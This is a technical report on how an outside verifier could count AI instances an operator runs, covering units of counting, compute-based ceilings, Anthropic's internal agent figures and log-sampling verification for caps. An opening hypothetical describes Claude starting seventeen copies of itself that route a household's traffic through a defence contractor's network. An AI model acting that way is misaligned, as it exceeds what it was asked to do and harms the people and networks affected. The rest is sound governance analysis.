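# Verifying how many AI instances an actor is running

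## What counts as one AI instance

An AI instance is one running copy of an AI model, working on its own stream of text or actions. The firm or state that runs the model (the operator) may have a handful of instances or several million, and the two can look much the same from outside the building. To verify the number, an outside party (the verifier) checks the operator's statement of what it runs (the declaration) against evidence that the operator cannot easily fake.

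A cap on the number of AI copies a company or country may run would be only as effective as the means of checking it. Counting copies would also let governments compare workforces, since two laboratories with the same number of employees have unequal workforces if one runs 300 software agents and the other runs 30,000.

The trouble starts before any measurement, with the question of what the verifier should count.

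### How a model runs

A language model is stored as a large file of weights, the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other. Using the model is called inference, and to do it the operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of AI chips. A big model does not fit on one chip, so the software splits the weights across several, which together hold one copy. The weights then stay in memory unchanged for as long as the server runs.

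Text enters the model as tokens, each roughly a short word or word fragment. The chips pass the tokens through the weights in a long series of multiplications to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two conversations with the same model use the same weights and differ only in the text so far and in their own cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the chips avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token.

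One copy of the weights can serve many conversations at once. Reading the weights from memory takes much of the time in each pass, so it is more efficient to compute the next token for many requests together, in a batch. The scheduling software constantly updates the batch, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. The operator sets the maximum batch size. A larger batch produces more tokens per second overall but slows each request.

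A stream starts when a request arrives. If the model is acting as an agent (software around it lets it run code, browse or send messages), the stream pauses whenever it has to wait, say for a test program to finish. During the pause the server can keep the cache, move it to cheaper storage, or delete it and rebuild it later from the text. A stream can also fork, which means the software continues the same text in two directions. Both branches share the cache for the text they have in common, so the second needs almost no extra resources until they diverge. Ending a stream means deleting its cache, but the stream can still resume from a saved transcript weeks later, on different chips in a different country. A paused agent may be only a text file on a disk, and whether it still counts as an instance depends on the definition, not on anything an inspection of the chips could show.

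### One assistant and its seventeen copies

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a hypothetical case that shows how quickly ordinary counting fails. In 2030, a householder accepts Claude's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a network service built on a GPT model, a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa device coordinates with all of them. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household's traffic has been running through a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, the logs list a Claude build that no one claims, and an outside AI-run mapping service reports that it only relayed data.

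The number of AIs that took part depends on how they are counted. There might be one Claude, since all the copies started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT service might be a separate participant or part of a single joint effort. Counting sets of weights gives three, plus whatever Alexa and the mapping service ran on. Counting streams gives at least eighteen for Claude alone, and a different total a minute later. Arbel and colleagues do not think a closer look at the machinery would settle the number. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary of their argument on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists the reasons: an AI has no lasting body, a conversation can move between chips and data centres mid-sentence, copies appear instantly and then diverge, and some agents last only seconds.

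They are concerned with liability, so they distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an action to the human behind it. "Thick" identity picks out which agent acted, so that a penalty can fall on the right one. An agent here is a unit with stable and coherent goals of its own. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each is content whenever either of them gets her way, Anna will happily take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. The correct number of agents therefore depends on how their goals relate to each other.

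Thin identity can be used for counting almost unchanged. A cap applies to an operator, so every stream must be matched to an owner, which is hard when the owner rents its chips or is based abroad. Registers and identifiers for agents are one proposed answer. Thick identity is poorly suited to counting. No instrument measures goals, and even a perfect measurement would give the wrong number for a cap, because an operator with a million copies of one model, all pursuing one aim, would count as running one agent. Someone who fears coordinated action by AIs may well care more about that single agent than about the million copies. But a limit on copies exists because a million copies can do a million people's worth of work, so it needs a unit that increases with the amount of work.

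### Candidate units

People count AIs in five units, which can give very different answers for the same machines. The table shows the count in each unit for an imaginary operator with 1,000 servers, each holding one copy of one model, under two settings of the scheduling software. A typical agent is assumed to generate text a fifth of the time and wait for the rest. All the figures are made up for illustration.

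| Unit | Batches of 50, each stream at 40 tokens a second | Batches of 25, each stream at 60 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simultaneous streams | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Agents with an open task | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| Tokens per day | 173 billion | 130 billion |
| Inference compute (servers in use) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Of the things that could be counted as an instance, a copy of the weights is the closest to a physical object. It occupies a known amount of memory on particular chips, where a verifier with enough access could in principle find it. But the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work the models are doing. One copy may serve a single stream or several hundred, an idle copy counts the same as a busy one, and a copy of a tiny model counts the same as a copy of the largest. It can also be unclear whether two copies are the same model,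 since operators often adapt one trained model into many variants by adding a small set of extra numbers to the shared weights.

Simultaneous streams fit the definition of an instance best, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. But the number of streams changes from second to second, so a rule would have to specify a peak or an average and the period over which to take it. Streams also differ in speed, so the imaginary operator can halve its count with one software setting and lose only a quarter of its output. And one worker may be several streams, since a common technique has the model write eight answers in parallel and keeps the best.

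Most people comparing AI workforces picture an agent with a lasting memory or a task. This is the natural unit for the comparison but probably the hardest to verify, because the boundaries of an agent exist only in the software around the model. A hundred streams that read and write one shared set of notes could count as one agent or a hundred, depending on how the operator's programmers arranged the database. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task, and the chips do the same arithmetic whether this counts as one agent or 101.

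Counting tokens per day avoids most of these problems. Forks and pauses don't affect the total, and companies that sell access to models already measure tokens for billing. But the same total can come from a thousand fast streams or ten thousand slow ones, and a token from a strong model is more useful than a token from a weak one. Converting tokens to "workers" also requires assuming how many tokens a worker produces in a day.

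Inference compute, the amount of arithmetic that chips do to run models, is the measure least like an instance and the easiest to tie to physical evidence, because chips have a maximum speed and draw electricity. But the number of instances that a given amount of compute supports depends on the size of the model and the quality of the software, and both change quickly. An operator that switches to a smaller model of similar ability can run many more instances on the same chips without any change in measured compute.

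The units an outsider can check, tokens and compute, are generally the least relevant to a cap's purpose. Any workable limit will probably have to cap the number of streams or agents, use tokens and compute as evidence, and convert between them by a method both sides accept.

### A count from inside Anthropic

Public figures for the number of agents at a company are rare. One comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post proposing that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that perform it, and how the companies divide their compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic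 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000 agents at the company at any one time.

Those two sentences describe different quantities, because a count for the company includes agents on every internal platform, not only the most-used one. Both counts leave out the copies of Claude that serve paying customers, which a cap on instances would presumably have to include. Neither sentence makes clear whether a waiting agent counts, whether a sub-agent counts separately from the agent that started it, or whether "at any one time" means an average or a typical busy hour.

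Other numbers that Anthropic released allow a rough check on the 30,000. An automatic monitor checks all of the agents' actions before they take effect, and Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. For 30,000 agents working around the clock, a billion decisions comes to one per agent every 80 seconds, which seems plausible for software that spends much of its time waiting for code to run. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If they all came from the same 30,000 concurrent agents, the average transcript would cover three to six minutes of work. Either most of these agents are very short-lived, or the transcripts cover a wider population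 than the 30,000. Anthropic could truthfully give its number of agents in the same month as 30,000 or 50 million, depending on whether it counts concurrent agents or transcripts.

Cross-checks like these would catch a careless false declaration. They would not catch a careful one, because an operator that invents a count can invent a matching number of decisions. To confirm the 30,000, a verifier would need several further things:

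- The counting rule, in enough detail that someone else applying it to the same records would get the same number. Business Today notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges the lack of standard methods.
- The session records for the platform, with the start and end of each stream and a link from each sub-agent to its parent.
- Some ground for believing that the records match what the chips computed, and that the model in the log is the model that ran.
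- A list of the other platforms and chips on which agents could have been running, with an account of what those were doing.

Anthropic's plans would meet part of this list. Anthropic intends to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the ones in its post. These evaluators could read the counting rule and rerun the query. This would show whether Anthropic had honestly reported what its platform recorded, but an evaluator who works through the company's own systems is not well placed to tell whether the platform recorded everything.

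An outside review of Anthropic gives some evidence of what such access yields. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but did not set out to check the number of agents. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended the decision.

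A count of instances should be easier to publish than an account of why research is speeding up, since the number reveals little. The session records behind the count are harder to publish because they contain the research itself, so outsiders would probably end up trusting the verifier's total. That may be enough for a public that wants a rough idea of the situation, but it is much weaker support for a treaty between rivals, each of which would want a verifier that the other had not chosen.

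Companies currently choose which unit to report and when. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. For example, a September 2026 OpenAI post on the company's progress towards automated research described researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. These sessions are another unit that could be counted.

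### Declared and undeclared instances

No working system counts AI instances, and there appears to be no detailed published proposal for one. Most of the literature on verifying AI agreements deals with training runs or total compute. Its most useful contribution here is the way *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides up the problem. This RAND working paper, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI models, data and code, and it splits the task into two goals with two parts each.

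One goal is to verify that declared uses of compute comply with the rules. This means checking that models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. When counting instances, the check on outputs would establish that the logged streams are real and came from the model named in the log. The check on properties would matter if a cap exempted small or weak models, because it would determine which streams count.

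The other goal is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. The verifier has to account for the whole capacity of the known data centres, which for counting instances means ruling out streams that ran on declared chips but were never logged. The verifier also has to establish that no one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips, where whole populations of instances could be running.

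A limit on instances leans much harder on the second goal than on the first. Suppose that a verifier confirms every one of 30,000 declared instances. It then knows that the operator runs at least 30,000, and a cap is a claim about the most that it runs. Only the search for undeclared use can supply that upper figure, and every chip that the verifier cannot account for raises it. Operators subject to a cap have no reason to invent instances that do not exist, so checking the declared ones closely would mostly confirm what nobody doubted. (In a contest over whose workforce is larger the incentive could reverse, and the first goal would matter more.)

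Baker and colleagues think states could eventually reach both goals through six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the layers that depend on hardware to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, whereas the layers that rely on people need comparatively little preparation. An engineer may well know about a secret data centre, but few employees would know how many streams a company was running at a given time.

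Their scope is also an imperfect fit for counting instances. They consider large-scale use of compute, meaning thousands of AI chips over several months. That threshold is sensible for rules on training a frontier model, which uses many chips for a long time. But an operator that already has the weights can load more copies within minutes and shut them down a few days later, so a check designed to detect months of activity could miss them entirely. A verifier of instance counts would have to monitor continuously or settle for a limit on how many instances the operator's chips could run.

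## Converting computing power into a number of instances

A verifier who cannot watch every stream can still work out the maximum number the operator's chips could run at once. An outsider can inspect or look up some of the inputs, but the operator controls the others, so this limit is looser than the simple arithmetic suggests.

### The formula

Chips that run a language model produce tokens at a rate equal to the arithmetic they do each second divided by the arithmetic each token takes. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025), a paper about measuring the efficiency of language models, derives serving speed from this ratio. Dividing again by the speed of one instance gives the number of instances:

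instances = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per instance)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate of such operations.

- Chips: only those running models for use, not those training new ones. Operators rarely publish the split, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (the Nvidia H100 is a widely used AI chip, and the unit expresses a mixed fleet as the number of H100s with the same computing power). About 44% of these, or 480,000, run models. With Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the organisation began publishing such estimates for five leading developers.
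- FLOP/s per chip: the maximum speed that the chip's design allows. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a scenario about rapid AI progress, lists 10^15 for the H100 and 2.5 × 10^15 for the newer B200, both for 16-bit numbers. Operators often run models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and on chips that support them each halving roughly doubles the speed.
- Utilisation: the share of that maximum that the chips achieve in practice. It falls when requests are scarce and when chips wait for data. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30%.
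- FLOP per token: this follows from the size of the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights), a multiplication and an addition. Many large models route each token through only part of the weights, and then only the "active" parameters count.
- Tokens per second per instance: how fast each stream runs, which the operator chooses.

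### An illustrative case

In an illustrative case, an operator has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. Its model has 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and each instance writes 40 tokens a second. Together the chips do 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for 150 million tokens a second, or 3.75 million instances, which is 37.5 per chip.

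The table changes one or more of the inputs and keeps the same 100,000 chips.

| Change to the case | Instances | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 million | 37 |
| 20 tokens a second | 7.5 million | 75 |
| 200 tokens a second | 750,000 | 7.5 |
| 5% utilisation | 625,000 | 6 |
| 50 billion active parameters | 7.5 million | 75 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 1.25 million | 12 |
| 20 tokens a second and 50 billion parameters | 15 million | 150 |
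| 200 tokens a second, 5% utilisation and 300 billion parameters | 42,000 | 0.4 |

The range of 50 to 300 billion is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, so it reflects uncertainty about a single well-known model. The last two rows differ by a factor of 360.

A verifier can count the chips and read their rating from the manufacturer's data, but the other three inputs depend on the operator's own software and choices. To enforce a cap, the verifier has to assume the values that give the most instances. Assuming full utilisation, 20 tokens a second and the 50-billion-parameter model gives 50 million instances. The operator in the basic case runs 3.75 million, so a ceiling calculated this way would allow it to run about thirteen times as many without being caught.

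### Memory, prompts and waiting

Arithmetic is often not what limits a chip, since it also has to read the weights from memory once in every pass. In Erdil's simplest version (one chip and short texts), the time per token is whichever of the two takes longer:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s)

An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second from memory, so the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at a batch of roughly 300 streams. With 30 streams the arithmetic takes a tenth as long as the reading, so utilisation cannot exceed 10%. A verifier therefore can't reasonably vary utilisation or batch size while holding the other fixed.

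Long texts make memory a tighter constraint. Each stream's cache grows with its text, and the chip reads the whole cache for every new token. Under Erdil's formula, a stream with 27,000 tokens of text on a model built like Meta's Llama 2 70B needs about 9 gigabytes of cache in 16-bit numbers. At 40 tokens a second, reading the caches of nine such streams takes up all of an H100's memory bandwidth. The nine caches would also fill its 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving no room for the weights. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could run 54 streams at 30% utilisation. Some newer designs shrink the cache, including one used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that compresses it heavily but needs extra arithmetic. Erdil expects that design to make arithmetic the limit again for long texts.

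Communication between chips matters more for a single very fast stream. Splitting a model over more chips shortens the time to read the weights but lengthens the time spent exchanging partial results. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B peaks at about 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s, and that adding more chips slows it down. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI hardware benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, gives a measured example from August 2026. An eight-chip B200 server has enough memory bandwidth, in theory, to run one stream of the GLM-5 model at about 1,500 tokens a second in 8-bit numbers, but TileRT, software written specifically for speed, reached 494.

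The formula also ignores the text that a model reads. Processing a token of input takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, and agents read far more than they write. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes coding sessions in which requests average about 27,000 tokens of input and outputs are often only a few hundred tokens. Most of the input repeats the previous request, so an operator that has kept the cache can skip processing the repeated part. In SemiAnalysis' own recorded sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens. A perfect cache could supply about 99.2% of that, leaving about 1,100 new tokens per request. If the agent then writes 300 tokens, the request takes nearly five times the arithmetic that the formula assumes, and the illustrative operator's 3.75 million instances fall to about 800,000. If the operator has deleted the cache, the chips have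 to process all 140,000 tokens again.

Waiting, by contrast, raises the number of instances, because the formula counts only streams that are writing. If agents again write for a fifth of the time, 3.75 million active streams correspond to almost 19 million agents with an open task. The fraction depends on the work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* uses simulated delays with a median of about one second and a maximum of five seconds, which suits searching files or running short tests, but an agent that starts an hour-long experiment is idle for nearly all of that hour.

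Converting streams to agents also requires knowing which streams belong together. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the firm worked with Anthropic to label each request in its recorded coding sessions with the agent that sent it and that agent's parent. Without these labels, a session that launches 20 sub-agents looks the same as 20 unrelated conversations.

### Many slow instances or few fast ones

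Of the settings an operator controls, batch size has the largest effect on the number of instances. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* has the clearest public measurements of this effect, from May 2026 tests on Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips of the B200 generation in one fast network. Each request had about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Dividing the number of requests in progress by the number of chips gives the streams per chip.

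| Tokens per second per stream | Requests in progress | Chips | Streams per chip | Tokens per second per chip, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | 4 | 36 | 0.1 | 61 |
| 164 | 180 | 36 | 5 | 1,149 |
| 91 | 2,253 | 44 | 51 | 7,698 |
| 43 | 4,301 | 24 | 179 | 12,660 |
| 18 | 16,130 | 32 | 504 | 14,659 |

From the top row to the bottom, each stream slows down 16-fold and the number of streams per chip rises about 4,500-fold. In the formula, the slowdown alone would raise the count only 16-fold. The rest of the increase comes from utilisation, which rises as the batches grow.

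The formula does well in the middle of this range. DeepSeek R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, so at 30% of the B200's 16-bit rating the formula predicts about 235 streams per chip at 43 tokens a second, and the measured figure is 179. At 286 tokens a second it predicts 35 streams per chip, but the measured figure is about one stream for every nine chips. The tests used 4-bit numbers, and at 43 tokens a second the chips ran at about 37% of their 16-bit rating but only about 9% of their 4-bit rating. A declared utilisation therefore means little unless the number format is also given.

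AI 2027 works through the same trade-off for an imagined 2027 fleet of 1,000 large chips, with the combined arithmetic capacity of 100,000 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With one copy of the weights per chip, the fleet has enough memory for 440,000 streams at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading each copy over ten chips and serving only ten streams per copy gives 1,000 streams at 1,350 tokens a second each, which cuts total output about 15-fold. These figures account only for memory. At two operations per parameter, the 440,000 streams would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, four times what the chips can do in 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, the formula gives about 33,000 streams at 45 tokens a second.

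Arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth each limit the number of streams an operator's chips can run, so a verifier should calculate all three limits and use the lowest. This ceiling is also harder to dispute, because the operator would have to contest a physical property of its chips.

### Checks against measurements and published estimates

Measurements from large deployments suggest that the illustrative case somewhat overstates the output of chips of the H100's generation. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, a group that develops software for serving models, reports 22,300 output tokens a second for each eight-chip H100 server, or about 2,800 per chip. The team behind vLLM, a widely used serving program, reports 2,200 per chip on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Both tests used DeepSeek models.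 Assuming that output is inversely proportional to the number of active parameters, a model with 100 billion active parameters would produce 800 to 1,000 tokens a second per chip on these systems, compared with 1,500 in the illustrative case.

Output at full load can also overstate a chip's capacity, because it may come from very slow streams. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per chip when each user must receive 50, on requests with 8,000 tokens of input. Even if all of those were output tokens, the H100 would be serving fewer than two streams, whereas the formula gives 81. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 tokens a second per chip for the newer B300 on the same test, enough for at most 36 streams.

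AA-AgentPerf comes closest to measuring concurrent agents directly. In this benchmark, Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions on a set of chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, adding agents until the system can no longer keep every agent above a minimum speed. At the slowest service level, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 system and 1.4 on the H200. NVIDIA gives that level as 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis' launch article gives 20. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up and warns that its set-up may have more room for improvement.

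The 41-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 is far larger than the difference in arithmetic speed, since the newer chip does only about 2.5 times as much arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Faster links between chips, larger memory and 4-bit arithmetic probably account for much of the rest. Declarations and treaties that add up chips as H100-equivalents would miss most of the gap. If Claude used the same resources as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which outsiders cannot confirm, Anthropic's 30,000 concurrent agents would need about 520 GB300 chips or 21,000 H200s.

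Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate uses the same arithmetic but expresses the result in human workers instead of streams. Its inputs are 480,000 H100-equivalents, which provide about 10^25 FLOP a day after allowing for utilisation, and 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5. Dividing the two gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and the combined median is 19 trillion.

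Epoch AI then needs the number of tokens in a human working day, and tries two approaches:

- A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which makes OpenAI's output equal to about 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, according to tests by METR. At that rate the output equals 2.4 to 24 million workers.

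The combined estimate is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI calls it speculative and limits it to tasks that AI can already do. At 40 tokens a second, about 5.5 million streams running all day would produce the same 19 trillion tokens. That total is close to 7 million only by coincidence. One stream produces about 3.5 million tokens a day, which equals 14 workers on the thinking-speed measure and between half a worker and four workers on the other.

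Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides a fleet's computing power by that of the human brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI's chips, roughly a seventieth of the main estimate (Epoch AI says a five-hundredth, which doesn't match its own figures). Two governments that agreed on a fleet's chips but used different methods could therefore differ by a factor of about 70 in their estimates of its workforce.

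### A cap on computing speed

A rule that limited computing directly would avoid these conversions. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes such a rule in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap the rate at which an AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s and the total computation behind any output at 10^27 FLOP, and both caps could change over time. Companies would also report any system running above 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He chose compute because inspectors can measure it and only a handful of companies make the relevant chips, though it is an imperfect proxy for what a system can do.

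The cap equals the full rated speed of the 100,000 chips in the illustrative case. The operator could run 3.75 million instances if a regulator applied the cap to rated speed, but could add chips until it reached 12.5 million if the cap applied to arithmetic done. The difference is greater for fast streams. At 286 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' chips were doing about 0.2% of their 16-bit rating, so a cap on arithmetic done would allow a fleet hundreds of times larger than a cap on rated speed would.

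The conversion also needs to specify a number format. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 figure assumes 16-bit numbers, but the B200 figure is only correct for 4-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take 400 B200s.

Whether the cap limits the number of instances depends on which computations count as one system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* defines a system by its "compute causal graph," which includes every computation that could have changed a given output, traced back through earlier AI outputs to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. The rate is the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time that output takes.

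Under that definition, streams that never exchange information have separate rates. An illustrative stream runs at 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about one 12-millionth of the cap, so an operator could run a billion unconnected streams without any of them coming close to it. If the streams exchange messages, each enters the others' graphs and their compute adds up. The cap would therefore restrict a large team of cooperating agents but not the same number of agents working separately, even if the separate agents did more work in total. It could not replace a limit on instances, and the verifier would have to find out which agents had communicated.

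The same appendix suggests a shortcut that gives a different answer. For a model running at a steady rate, the compute rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster, whether or not its streams are related. This is much easier to check, but it limits instances only within each cluster, so an operator with ten separate clusters could run up to the limit on each one.

To cap an operator's instances, the rule would have to limit the combined rated speed of all the operator's chips. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet for running models comes to 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, so OpenAI would have been at nearly five times the limit in 2025. Setting the cap at that level would mean ordering an existing business to shrink.

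A fixed limit would also allow more instances every year as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance on image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and he expects regulators may need to lower the cap in response. If language models followed the same trend, the 3.75 million instances would become nearly 60 million equally capable ones after three years, on the same chips and under the same cap.

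## Metering inference and re-running samples of the log

An upper limit calculated from the chips alone can be more than ten times the number of instances actually running. For a closer estimate, the verifier needs the operator's records of what the chips did and a way to test them. The usual proposal is that the operator logs every request and the verifier re-runs a random sample of the logged work on machines the operator does not control. Researchers have developed this method to detect theft of model weights, false statements about which model ran, and breaches of rules on AI development. None appears to have used it to count instances, although the records contain most of the information needed for a count.

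### The procedure

The most detailed design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya has in mind an arms-control agreement between rival states. Adapted to instances, the procedure has five steps:

1. The operator logs each request. An entry gives the input, the output, the model, the chips that did the work, the start and end times, and the agent that sent the request.
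2. The operator commits to the entry by sending the verifier its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. The verifier cannot recover the entry from the hash, but changing even one character of the entry would produce a different hash.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and the operator supplies the entries behind them.
4. Trusted machines run the declared model on the logged input and compare the result with the logged output.
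5. Both sides investigate anything that does not match.

The operator has to commit to its log entries before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, so it cannot correct only those. The verifier can also recheck old hashes months later with better software, which an operator planning to cheat would have to anticipate.

A check can fail in three ways. If the operator cannot produce an entry that matches the hash, the operator has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work or recorded a setting wrongly, or some equipment may be faulty. If the trusted machines produce different results, they release none, and the two sides have to find out why. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as cheating, and that it will deter less if operators can pass off cheating as bugs. The two sides would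 have to learn the typical false alarms in advance and agree on how to resolve the rest. The draft leaves the details open.

Storing the log is easy. The illustrative operator with 3.75 million instances generates about 13 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes each, those tokens fill 52 terabytes, or a few large hard drives. Inputs add to that, but most of an agent's input repeats text already in the log. The harder problem is that the operator decides what goes into the log. To address this, Cankaya has devices on the network cables compute the hashes, while other proposals have the chips sign the log.

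### From a log to a number of instances

An entry's start and end times show how long its stream was open. Adding up these durations gives the average number of simultaneous streams:

average streams = total time that all streams were open ÷ length of the period

An operator that handles 100 million requests a day, each open for 43 seconds, runs about 50,000 streams on average. To find the peak, the verifier counts the log entries open at each moment. To count agents, it groups the requests by session and includes the time each session spends waiting. If the same 100 million requests belong to 6 million agent sessions that each last an hour, the operator has 250,000 agents with an open task on average.

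Re-running a log entry can show that the declared model turns the logged input into the logged output, but not how long the stream took or which agent sent the request. The instance count is proportional to stream duration, so if an operator logged every stream at half its true duration, every sampled entry would still match but the declared count would be half the real one.

The verifier therefore has to check the times separately. In Cankaya's design, both sides record when each hash arrives, so the verifier has its own record of roughly when each response left the servers. The hardware's speed also sets a minimum duration for each response. At 494 tokens a second, the fastest measured speed in the SemiAnalysis example above, a 2,000-token response takes about four seconds.

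Batch size gives the count more directly. Adding up the batch sizes of all copies of the weights at one moment gives the number of streams being processed, without using durations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that operators record batch size, as one whole number per pass, because it affects how the chips round their results, not to count streams.

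### How many entries to check

Suppose that a share e of the entries is false and the verifier re-runs k entries picked at random. Each pick lands on a true entry with probability 1 − e, so all k of them do with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance of catching at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − e)^k

With 300 picks and 1% of the entries false, the chance is about 95%. The table gives the figures from Cankaya's system overview.

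| Entries re-run | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false | Largest false share still possible after a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The length of the log does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion entries as about a million, and checking a very large log takes relatively little compute. In the bit-exact paper, Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at 30% utilisation could do in under four hours. OpenRouter, which passes its users' requests to many different models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day,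 and the sample would take about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed for that traffic. Agents send longer requests, and re-running 3,200 of them at 100,000 tokens each would take the H100 two and a half days.

Cankaya's paper gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its log by sampling 3,200 requests in 50 batches of 64. This holds only if the false entries are scattered. If the operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have only 50 samples, and the chance would fall to about 5%. Picking 3,200 single requests from different batches avoids this problem.

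Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya assumes an operator that cheats only when it expects to stay hidden, and it fails if it is caught even once. If 0.1% of the log is false, a verifier making 300 checks a day has a 26% chance of catching a false entry on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

These percentages describe entries rather than instances, and one false entry may understate a batch by a single stream or by several hundred. More importantly, the verifier can only pick entries that exist. If an operator runs 7.5 million instances, logs half of them truthfully and leaves out the rest, e is zero, and the verifier could re-run the whole log without finding anything wrong. The verifier therefore also needs compute accounting, which compares the log with everything the chips could have done.

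### Why the same request can give different results

The sampling formula works only if true entries always pass, and with language models they often don't.

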